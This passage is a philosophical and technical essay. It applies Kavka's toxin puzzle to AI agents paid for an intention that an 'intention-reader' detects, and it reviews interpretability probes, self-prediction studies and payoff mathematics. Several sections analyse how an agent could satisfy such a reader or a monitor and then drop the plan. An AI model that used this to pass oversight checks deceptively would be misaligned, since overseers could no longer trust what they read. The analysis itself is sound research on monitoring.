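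A harder case is an agent in which such states reliably lead to action during ordinary work, but never when someone has paid the agent for being in the state. The state is an intention if judged by its usual role, but not if judged by its role in offers like this one. The reason constraint implies that it is not an intention, since this agent sees no reason to run the job. A contract for an AI system would have to specify the range of situations in which the state must lead to action. If that range includes situations in which the agent has already been paid, the intention-reader is partly predicting what the agent will do.

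The state might also be inactive at step 10. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes active at a given time, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from those only ready to become active, which it would encode in its weights. For example, a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An agent that has decided to run the job may be busy with something else at step 10, and a scan of its activations could miss the decision. The engineers could ask about the job at that moment to activate the decision, but an agent that had decided nothing could then produce the state they were looking for in response.

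Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals have a recognisable internal form. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They explain this by multiple realizability, the idea that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal arrangements. This result is more of a problem for a universal state reader than for one that engineers build for a single model. Those engineers could use many examples of that model's activations, while the classifier had to find something common to the raw weights of many separate networks. But Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that one system may contain several mechanisms for pursuing the same goal.

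### Forecasting what the agent will do

To build a conduct reader, the engineers could run a copy of the agent from step 10 to step 50 and see whether it runs the job, without finding anything resembling an intention at step 10. The copy would have to receive the message at step 11 that the credits had arrived, or it would face a different decision. If the agent's behaviour varied by chance, the engineers could run many copies and pay if a large enough share ran the job. For a simple program, they might be able to work out the answer from the code.

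The agent's payment now depends on a prediction of its choice, as in Newcomb's problem, except that the agent sees the credits arrive before it chooses. Whether it should then run the job depends partly on whether it should evaluate that act alone or the whole policy that the intention-reader inspected.

With a conduct reader, an agent can earn the credits without intending anything. If a separate program will launch the job from the agent's account at step 50 whatever the agent decides, a correct forecast of the account's activity will earn the agent the credits. Some reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, might also earn them this way. "Model-free" agents look up an action for their current situation without predicting its consequences, so nothing in such an agent at step 10 has to be about step 50. The engineers could still look up what it does when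 it reaches step 50 and give it the credits.

Even so, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that model-free agents can have intentions. They cite the legal scholar Antony Duff, for whom a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Duff's definition does not require a plan, but it is about the intention with which someone acts, so a model-free agent could satisfy it at step 50 even if at step 10 it had no intention about step 50.

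A conduct reader can also refuse to pay an agent that has the intention. Suppose the agent has firmly decided to run the job, but the reader correctly forecasts that the machine will fail at step 30. Under Kavka's contract, the agent would still get the money.

Some philosophers doubt that having an intention involves anything more than what good predictions of behaviour capture. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the interpretationism of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, on which having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested part of this idea and concluded that, at least in the settings it studied, "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable language models do. An intention about a later step might be harder to use for prediction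 than a belief. Rajcic and Søgaard contrast Dennett's approach with theories on which an agent's reasons are internal causes of its actions. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a particular model fits a system and does not reveal an objective property of the system.

If intentions are internal causes, the agent either has the intention at step 10 or lacks it, and a good enough state reader could tell which. On the interpretationist view, the evidence for an intention is the agent's whole pattern of behaviour, including what it does at step 50. An agent that collects the credits and then runs the job is puzzling, because running it looks irrational. An interpreter could explain this by supposing that the agent cares about keeping to its plans. But an agent that cares about this has a reason to run the job, so it is no longer in the position of Kavka's agent.

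### What a formal test of intention finds

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, also gives a formal version of its test, which applies to whole policies and not just to single actions. It covers the intention with which an agent chooses its policy, and they distinguish this from an intention for the future. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is the reason it chose the policy. To test this, one compares the policy the agent chose, π, with another that it could have chosen, π′. One then guarantees a set of outcomes Y, so that they turn out as they would have under π even if the agent follows π′. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

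expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y guaranteed

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. The full definition also identifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

The requirement about smaller sets excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed would not change his mind, so he does not intend to destroy it.

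Now suppose the agent faces an accurate conduct reader and chooses the policy of running the job, which is worth 900 credits. The alternative is the policy of skipping it:

| What the test guarantees | Value of the policy of skipping the job | At least 900? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The payment | 1,000 | Yes |
| The job running | −100 | No |
| Both | 900 | Yes, but the payment alone is enough |

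By this test, the agent intends to get paid but does not intend to run the job. Running it is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car, even though the agent foresees it with certainty. The definition also counts means as intended, but the real job is not a means to the payment, because it runs 39 steps after the credits arrive and does not cause them to be paid. The copy causes the payment by running the job in the reader's simulation. If the test guaranteed that the copy would run the job, skipping the real job would be worth 1,000 credits, so the agent does intend the copy to run it. With a text reader, the agent intends to get the sentence into its plan, and with a state reader, it intends to be in the right state. In each case, the agent intends whatever the reader checks, but does not intend to run the real job.

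The result would be different if the agent valued the job. If the file were worth 150 credits to it, the policy of running the job would be worth 1,050. Skipping the job would be worth 1,000 with the payment guaranteed, 50 with the job guaranteed, and 1,050 with both, so the agent would intend both. If the file were worth only 60 credits, the guaranteed payment alone would again be enough, and the agent would not intend to run the job. The test therefore includes something like a strict form of the reason constraint, because running the job has to be worth more to the agent than it costs. An intention-reader using this definition would never find an intention to drink in an agent that, like Kavka's, gains nothing from drinking.

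The definition also leaves out what Bratman considers most important about intentions, which is that they persist over time. Ward and colleagues model an agent that makes a single decision, the choice of a whole policy. They say this captures commitment because choosing the policy commits the agent to its future decisions. Bratman's intentions have to last from step 10 to step 50, but the model has no later moment at which the agent could reconsider. If the test is applied at step 50 instead, the agent has the credits whatever it does, so it cannot intend to get paid. Skipping the job is then worth more than running it even if nothing is guaranteed, so an agent that ran the job would have no intended outcome at all.

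A second version of the definition uses the agent's behaviour, so an observer does not need to know its utilities. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for agents that respond optimally to every such change and switch policies only when they gain by it. They tried the behavioural version on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. Ward and colleagues counted this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

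An observer could do the same with the agent in the example by telling it that it will get the 1,000 credits regardless. If the agent then drops the job from its plan, the payment was its reason for including the job. The observer could also tell the agent that another program will run the job anyway. The agent would then be in the position of Mele's Ted, who will drink the toxin whatever he intends. If it still tries to satisfy the intention-reader, getting the job done was not its reason.

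Such interventions can mislead, as another of the GPT-4 examples shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent that its payment is guaranteed could mislead in a similar way, because the agent might change its plan after concluding that someone is testing its reasons.

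## How well plans can be read from today's models

Kavka stipulated that his machine was accurate. Engineers who offered an AI agent 1,000 credits for forming an intention would have to show that what they read at step 10 was related to what the agent did at step 50. Researchers can already read some of a language model's choices before it writes them down. In almost all of their experiments, though, the choice comes a few words later or at the end of one stretch of reasoning, and the model receives no new information in between. The person in Kavka's puzzle decides whether to drink the toxin the next afternoon, after the money has arrived.

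### Rhymes chosen a line ahead

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme for the second line of a couplet before writing that line or only when it reaches the end. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model ended that line with "rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

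These features also influenced the words in between. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model rewrote the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". When they injected a word they chose into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. In one poem they also tried this at other positions, and it worked only at the line break.

Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token (a word or a piece of one), the lens finds the pattern of activity that, averaged over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. Applied partway through a text, it lists words the model is disposed to produce, including some it never writes. After a first line ending in "night", the lens showed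 "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model finished with "the coming fight". The researchers then replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light" and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The model finished with "the morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

Another experiment is closer to a decision about what to do. The model saw a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, along with a report that the last result had made it happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but the lens strongly showed only the appropriate one, such as "repeat" after a happy result. Swapping the two strategies reversed the model's choice in both directions. So the lens had picked up which option the model was going to take, not just the options it had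 read about. However, the model answered immediately, so it had no time to change its mind.

The lens can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it would miss an intention such as "run the job at step 50 even if the credits have arrived". It also misses some information that the model uses routinely. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the character count never appeared in the lens. An agent that carried out its plans out of habit might similarly run the job without the lens showing any sign of it beforehand. The lens also shows concepts that a model is only thinking about. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the lens's top result.

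*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict standard: a model plans a word only if the same internal representation causes both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, as when a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* uses simpler techniques that work across many models, and reports that steering a model's activations can change the rhyme it writes or the answer it gives to a question.

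### Decisions readable before the reasoning

Reasoning models produce long chains of thought, so there is more time between reading a decision and seeing it carried out. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied decisions about whether to use a tool, such as a function that sets a speaker's volume. They recorded the activations of two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first token of reasoning, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of test questions. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

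The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction matched what the model did almost perfectly. To test whether the early signal influenced the decision, the researchers pushed the activations toward or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions the models made after reasoning. A push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for a song when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally explained that it couldn't play music, but after the push it set the volume to 100 and wrote reasoning to justify this. Some of the requests came with no tools at all, so the probe may sometimes have been detecting that the request itself had already determined the decision.

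Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar experiment on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using questions with two possible answers. Their probe read the last token before the reasoning. It scored at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether social behaviour was acceptable, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports questions, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than equally strong steering in a random direction, although random steering also changed many answers.

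Logical deduction was the task where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. They probably had not settled on an answer before they started, so there was less for the probe to find. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows this more clearly in tasks that a model has to work through step by step. It tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on the tasks. One task was to work out whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe could not read the smaller model's answer until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy jumped from about 50% to over 90%. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar jump for a model deciding whether to act or abstain. A probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a classifier that saw only the text (0.631), then 0.976 at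 the end.

If an agent doesn't decide whether to run the job until step 50, there is no decision to read at step 10. A state reader that finds none at that step is working correctly and should not pay out.

A probe can also predict a model's final answer without detecting a decision. Just before the model writes a word, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that word, so if the word is the final answer, the probe may be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities using puzzles with several candidate answers. They used only runs in which the model eventually answered correctly, and took readings just before it first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict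 its final answer.

| Model | Accuracy on the next candidate named | Accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (chance 23.4%) | 22.1% (chance 18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (chance 24.4%) | 24.0% (chance 19.2%) |

The probe could detect an artificial answer signal that the researchers planted at a tenth of full strength, so it was not simply too weak to find a final answer. They also report a counterexample from Qwen3-8B, which answered general knowledge questions with its thinking mode on. In that test, a different probe read the final answer much better than it read the next candidate. The model, task and probe had all changed, so the researchers could not tell which made the difference.

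If engineers scan the agent just as it writes "Step 50: run the job" in its plan, they may detect only that it is about to write those words. They would learn more by scanning it while it was working on something else, as long as its decision about the job was active enough to detect then.

### Models' predictions about themselves

Engineers could also ask the agent what it will do. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), how well models' answers match their behaviour depends on the questions and on when they are asked. When fine-grained questions came in the same session as the behaviour, models acted on their stated intentions about as reliably as people do. When the questions and the behaviour came in separate sessions, the match disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but barely changed for a test of honesty. The offer of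 1,000 credits takes place in one session, which should help, but the credits arrive between the question and the act, which may weaken the match.

A model can predict its own behaviour without knowing anything particular about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about capable AI assistants in general, and finds that asking a model about itself makes its answers no more accurate. It concludes that models have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". An agent with only such a theory might wrongly expect to run the job because it thinks AI assistants usually carry out their plans. The belief constraint would then not stop it from intending to run the job.

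*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Laine and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 predicted their own outputs somewhat well. However, when two rules applied equally well to a situation, models were only marginally better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports that training helps, but interprets the gains as better knowledge of how the model behaves, not direct access to the causes of its behaviour.

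Predicting its own response to a changed situation seems especially hard for a model. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model, to find a small change to a case in house-price data that would change its own decision. Telling it to explicitly predict its own answers while it reasoned raised its success rate only from 21.44% to 23.34%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate context.

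The same difficulty affects Newcomb-like questions. If a model answers that it would take only the opaque box, the answer might be a prediction of its own behaviour or an opinion about what is rational. Neither would show what the model would do at step 50, with the credits already in its account.

### From a few words to forty steps

None of the probing studies tests whether a decision survives news like the arrival of the credits, but Cox and colleagues came closest. When they replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, one of the tasks where their probe had been nearly perfect. A few sentences of contrary reasoning can therefore change an early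 decision even when a probe can read it easily and it survives the removal of the model's own reasoning.

A model's plan can also change without new information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents' preferred actions during reasoning and compared them with the agents' reports about their surroundings. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred action came with a change in whether any of the six reports was correct. An engineer who monitored what the agent believed about the job, the credits and the machine would probably miss many changes in what it was going to do.

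An intention formed at step 10 may also not last until step 50. A language model has no memory apart from its weights, the text in front of it and the activations it computes from that text. If the full transcript is still there at step 50, the model can recompute its state at step 10 and use it. But many agents run for so long that their software has to shorten the transcript. If it summarises steps 1 to 20, the model can no longer recompute the state that the engineers read at step 10, and has only the parts of the decision recorded in the summary or the plan file. An accurate reading at step 10 could then be a poor guide to step 50 even though the agent never reconsidered.

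Engineers could estimate the agent's behaviour from its record, without looking for an internal state. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, count how often an agent takes each action in each kind of state and where those actions lead. They measure its intention to fulfil a desire as the probability that it will do so from its current state, adding up all the routes by which it could. An observer attributes the intention only if this probability is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the agent has run 95 of every 100 jobs it scheduled during ordinary work. Its intention to run the job would be 0.95. But if it has run only 5 of every 100 jobs after collecting the payment for planning them, its intention in those cases would be 0.05. The engineers would get the lower number only if they had seen the agent in that situation and had recorded the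 payment.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe the more general problem of telling a goal from a slightly more specific one. A mouse, for example, might want cheese, or want it only with olives. Likewise, a probe trained on ordinary work has no examples that distinguish an agent that intends to run the job from one that intends to run it unless the credits have arrived.

A forecast can also be accurate without detecting any plan. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's state after its first reasoning step predicted whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.787. The model presumably did not intend its wrong answers. The paper's title calls this signal "diagnostic, not causal". A conduct reader could use such a signal, but a state reader that used it would be detecting something other than an intention.

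### An experiment with the offer itself

No published study appears to have made Kavka's offer to a language model while reading its internal states. Researchers could do this with an open-weight model, whose activations they can record, acting as the agent that manages computing jobs over 60 steps. They should avoid Kavka's story about a billionaire and a toxin, because the model has probably read discussions of it and might repeat a philosopher's answer.

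They would first train a probe on ordinary work, with no offers. At step 10, some agents would have a reason to run a job at step 50 and others would not. The researchers would label the examples by whether the agent later ran the job, but they would also cancel some jobs or raise their cost along the way, so that having a plan and carrying it out sometimes came apart. They would compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the agent's text, and take the readings while the agent was busy with something else. Then they would stop training the probe and use it in several versions of the offer:

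| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| 1,000 credits for running the job | Whether the probe finds a plan that the agent has good reason to carry out |
| 1,000 credits for intending to run it, at a cost of 100 if it runs | Kavka's case |
| 1,000 credits for intending to run it, with no cost for running it | Whether the agent can intend something for a reward when it has no reason against it |
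| 1,000 credits whatever the probe finds | Whether the agent still plans to run the job when its intention earns nothing |
| No offer, but a full description of the job | Whether the probe reacts to the topic alone |

The fourth version uses the method of *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to seek emergency care but would not say whether to chew some aspirin. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 said yes.

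The researchers would run many copies of each agent from step 10 to step 50. They would tell some copies that the credits had arrived and others that the probe had found no intention. This would show how often an agent that passed the reading then ran the job, and whether news of the payment changed its behaviour. To check that the state the probe had detected functioned as an intention, the researchers would erase it in some further copies and, as a control, erase an unrelated state of the same size in others.

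They should also ask separate copies at step 10 whether they will run the job once the credits arrive. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task that could serve as a template for this question. The model is given an ethical dilemma, predicts the probabilities it will give to each option after reasoning step by step, and then does the reasoning. Comparing the agents' predictions with what the copies did would show whether agents that passed the reading had expected to run the job, and whether they were right.

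If the probe worked in the first version but rarely found an intention in Kavka's version, that would support Kavka's claim that the reward cannot produce the intention. If it often found one and the agents then skipped the job, the researchers would have to check whether the probe was responding to the topic rather than an intention, and whether the agents had wrongly predicted that they would run the job. The most surprising result would be agents that passed the reading and then spent 100 credits on a useless file. Before concluding that these agents had kept an intention for its own sake, the researchers would have to ask them whether they understood that the credits were already theirs.

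## Expected payoffs when the reader errs or the agent may change its mind

Any intention-reader built today would make mistakes, and an AI agent might drop its plan after the reader had examined it. Kavka's story excludes both possibilities, because his scanner is always right and his agent can foresee what she will do. Given probabilities for both, one can calculate the expected gain from being the sort of agent that drinks. That gain depends on how much more likely agents that will drink are to be paid than agents that won't, and on whether the reader detects that an agent is likely to change its mind.

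### Forming the intention as a move

Decision theorists often draw a problem as a tree, where each fork is a choice or a chance event and each ending has a payoff. A plan says what the agent will do at every choice it reaches by following the plan. Van Hees and Roy argue that for an ideal agent, which has full information and can think without using time or effort, an intention to act is usually just a plan of this kind. But this does not work for intentions that have autonomous effects.

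Van Hees and Roy begin with an example from Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorise the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. If the decision tree includes only "bomb" and "don't bomb", the two have the same plan, yet a court might prosecute only Terror Bomber. Van Hees and Roy distinguish the two plans by adding a chance event at the start that determines whether the children are at school. Terror Bomber plans to bomb only if they are, and Strategic Bomber plans to bomb either way. The payoffs can then depend on the agent's plan as well as on what happens.

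The toxin puzzle needs a further change, because the billionaire pays the agent for having acquired an intention by midnight. In the tree that van Hees and Roy draw for it, forming the intention is therefore a move:

```
Before midnight             Next day

Form the intention -----+-- Drink ........... $1,000,000 and sick
                        |
                        +-- Don't drink ..... $1,000,000 and not sick

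Don't form it ............................... no money and not sick
```

They assume that nobody offers the agent the drink unless she has formed the intention to drink it. This rules out drinking the toxin for no benefit, which no one would choose anyway.

They then place two requirements on a rational agent. The payoff requirement is that she does not adopt a plan while passing over another with a higher expected payoff. The consistency requirement concerns intentions to form an intention. If her plan includes forming the intention to do something, and she will later be able to do it, her plan must also include doing it. In other words, she cannot intend to intend to drink while planning not to drink. The tree allows three plans, and none of them meets both requirements:

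| Plan | Highest payoff? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't form the intention | No | Yes |
| Form it and drink | No | Yes |
| Form it and don't drink | Yes | No |

Van Hees and Roy conclude that the puzzle arises because the agent's preferences clash with the consistency between her intention to drink and her intention to form that intention. They reject the view that it comes from a simple clash between what she intends and what she prefers.

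The tree assigns a million dollars to the last plan in the table, in which the agent forms the intention while planning not to drink, although no one with that plan would be paid under Kavka's scanner. If we remove that plan, the best one left is to form the intention and drink. The conflict then arises the next day, when the agent can still do better by not drinking.

Their general result, Proposition 6.1, applies to any tree in which an agent can form the intention to do one thing and later has a choice between doing it and doing something else. They say that for every such tree, some payoffs make it impossible to meet both requirements, assuming that the agent's intentions can all be carried out together and that they settle every choice in advance. The proof assigns a payoff of 1 to endings in which the agent reaches the later choice and does the other thing, and 0 to all other endings.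 On the toxin tree, these are the payoffs of an offer in which the illness is exactly as bad as the money is good. The result shows that the conflict does not depend on billionaires or poison, but not that it is common. With the payoffs of an ordinary intention, such as the intention to catch a train, the best plan is to form the intention and carry it out.

The consistency requirement is also easier to defend for ideal agents than for real ones. Van Hees and Roy grant that people often revise their intentions when something unforeseen happens, but nothing unforeseen can happen to an agent with full information. A real agent can sincerely plan to drink and still have some chance of not drinking, which is different from planning not to drink.

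### How accurate the reader has to be

Suppose the payment is worth *M* to the agent and the illness costs it *c*. The reader pays an agent that will drink with probability *h*, its hit rate, and an agent that will not drink with probability *f*, its false-pay rate. An agent that will drink suffers the illness whether or not it gets the money, so their expected payoffs are:

- an agent that will drink: *hM* − *c*
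- an agent that will not drink: *fM*

The agent that will drink does better when (*h* − *f*)*M* is greater than *c*, or when *h* − *f* is greater than *c*/*M*. If the payment is worth 1,000,000 and the illness costs 10,000, the gap between *h* and *f* has to be above 0.01. If the payment is worth 100 and the illness costs 10, the gap has to be above 0.1. The threshold is also 0.1 for the offer of 1,000 credits for intending to run a job that costs 100.

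Only the gap matters for this comparison, and a reader that pays nearly everyone may have a smaller gap than one that rarely pays. For a payment of 1,000,000 and a cost of 10,000:

| *h* | *f* | Gap | Agent that will drink | Agent that will not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 940,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 290,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.005 | 980,000 | 985,000 |

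The reader in the middle row denies payment to 70% of the agents that will drink, but drinkers still do slightly better than non-drinkers. The reader in the bottom row pays 99% of drinkers, but it distinguishes them from non-drinkers so poorly that drinkers do worse.

These thresholds are low compared with what probes can do. *Why2Speak* reported an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 for a probe predicting a model's choice well before the model finished reasoning. If the probe's scores for the two groups followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.65 would give a gap of about 0.21 at the best cut-off, twice what the offer of 1,000 credits requires. But a probe with a large gap on ordinary work might have almost none on this offer, because an agent that will drop the job when the credits arrive may look just like one that will run it.

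Engineers would therefore have to measure the gap on the offer itself, which is difficult if the gap is small. If the reader pays about half of all agents, engineers would need roughly 20,000 trials with each group to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from no gap, and about 200 for a gap of 0.1. If the reward is very large, a tiny gap might be enough to justify becoming a drinker, but an agent would rarely have good evidence that the gap existed.

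The calculation compares two agents but does not show what either should do after the reader has paid. By then, drinking lowers the agent's payoff by *c* with no benefit in return, however accurate the reader was.

### A lie detector and a recommendation nobody can follow

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, also allowed the reader to err. His brain scanner works as a lie detector, judging whether what the agent says about her intention is true. The billionaire makes the offer on Monday, the agent states her intention during the test on Tuesday, the money arrives on Wednesday, and the agent drinks or doesn't drink on Thursday. She has four options, because she can intend to drink or not, and she can tell the truth about her intention or lie.

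The detector's sensitivity is the probability that it recognises a lie, and its specificity is the probability that it recognises a true statement. In Wapner's worked example, the payment is worth 1,000,000, the illness costs 100,000, the sensitivity is 0.80 and the specificity is 0.90. The expected payoffs are:

| | Tells the truth | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends to drink** | 800,000 | 700,000 |
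| **Does not intend to drink** | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The top left figure is the value of a 90% chance of the million, minus the cost of the illness. The figure to its right is for someone who intends to drink but says she doesn't. She gets the money if the detector catches her lie, since the billionaire then concludes that she intends to drink. The bottom right figure is for someone who pretends that she will drink and has a 20% chance of not being caught.

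Under this model, the agent therefore does best to intend to drink and truthfully say so. The honest drinker's hit rate of 0.90 exceeds the lying non-drinker's false-pay rate of 0.20 by 0.70, and a gap of 0.10 would be enough. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, each would only need to exceed 0.55. Wapner puts current estimates for real lie detectors between 0.70 and 0.80 on both measures, so on his figures the recommendation would already apply to existing technology.

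He nevertheless calls the model a failure, because it shows the best option without showing that a rational person can take it. Like Kavka, he reasons that she can see on Monday that she will have no reason to drink on Thursday, so she cannot honestly intend to. She therefore cannot choose the top row of the table, and her best remaining option is to lie and hope to be paid, which is worth 200,000. Wapner calls this an example of the "curse of rationality". Someone who irrationally believed that drinking on Thursday could affect Wednesday's payment might sincerely intend to drink, and would have a much better chance of getting the money.

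He uses an analogy from golf to explain why the intention requires a real prospect of acting. A golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight. But the golfer has to intend to follow through to swing properly, and one who knows that an injury will prevent the follow-through cannot make the right swing. The analogy explains why a person who is certain she won't drink the toxin cannot form the intention to drink it. It is less helpful in explaining why she is certain, because no injury prevents her from drinking, and she expects not to drink only because she expects to see no reason to.

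The model's arithmetic is sound, and its table correctly shows that people who will drink do better than people who won't. The word "failure" is fair only if the table is meant as advice to the person taking the test. A developer deciding which kind of AI agent to build might be able to choose the top row, even if an agent already facing the offer could not.

Wapner's table also leaves out an option that the tree includes, in which someone intends to drink but later changes her mind. He subtracts the cost of the illness from both payoffs in the top row, so he assumes that anyone who intends to drink on Tuesday will drink on Thursday. Someone who told the truth about her intention on Tuesday and changed her mind on Thursday would have an expected payoff of 900,000, more than any option in the table. She could not plan to change her mind, but she might, and a model that allows for this has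 to include its probability.

### An agent that might reconsider

Let *r* be the probability that an agent reconsiders after the reading and decides not to drink, so the agent drinks with probability 1 − *r*. Getting paid could itself prompt the agent to reconsider, since it would then be certain that the money has arrived. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, describes a similar problem for someone who knows that she has the character of a one-boxer. She can infer that the predictor has filled the opaque box, and then it seems obvious that she should take both boxes.

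How much a tendency to reconsider costs the agent depends on how the reader responds to it. Suppose the reader's chance of paying falls in a straight line from *h* for an agent that is certain to drink to *f* for one that is certain not to. It then pays an agent that reconsiders with probability *r* with a chance of *h* − *r*(*h* − *f*). That agent has a 1 − *r* chance of suffering the illness, so its expected payoff is

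[*h* − *r*(*h* − *f*)]*M* − (1 − *r*)*c*

which can be rearranged as

*hM* − *c* − *r*[(*h* − *f*)*M* − *c*].

The first part is what a sure drinker would get, and the rest is what the agent loses by being prone to reconsider. The expression in the last brackets is positive exactly when the gap between *h* and *f* is above the threshold. In that case, increasing *r* lowers the agent's expected payoff, so the best value of *r* is 0. If the gap is below the threshold, the best value is 1. Under this assumption, a value between 0 and 1 is best only when the gap is exactly at the threshold, where every value of *r* is equally good.

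Suppose instead that the reader does not register *r* at all, so it pays the agent with probability *h* however likely it is to change its mind. The expected payoff is then *hM* − (1 − *r*)*c*, which rises with *r*. The table compares the two readers when *h* is 0.95, *f* is 0.05, the payment is worth 1,000,000 and the illness costs 10,000:

| *r* | Reader registers *r* | Reader does not register *r* |
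|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| 0.1 | 851,000 | 941,000 |
| 0.5 | 495,000 | 945,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 950,000 |

With the first reader, an agent with a 50% chance of reconsidering gets little more than half of what an agent certain to drink gets. With the second, an agent always does better by changing its mind, but the gain is never more than what avoiding the illness is worth. So whether an agent gains from being disposed to reconsider depends on whether the reader detects that disposition.

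A disposition to reconsider can lower the agent's expected payoff even if the reader detects it poorly. If the reader's chance of paying falls by only a fraction *s* of the amount assumed above, the disposition still lowers the payoff as long as *s*(*h* − *f*)*M* is greater than *c*. With the numbers in the table, *s* only has to be greater than one ninetieth, and for a payment of 100 and a cost of 10, greater than one ninth. When the payment is large compared with the cost, an agent should worry about even a faint sign of its unreliability, because a small reduction in its chance of payment outweighs the illness it might avoid.

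The straight line is an assumption, and a reader could respond to *r* differently. According to the belief constraint, an agent can have the intention unless it believes that it probably won't drink. A reader that followed this rule might pay with probability 0.95 if the agent was at least as likely to drink as not, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. The agent would then do best at *r* = 0.5, with an expected payoff of 945,000, slightly more than the sure drinker gets. At *r* = 0.51, its expected payoff would drop to about 45,000.

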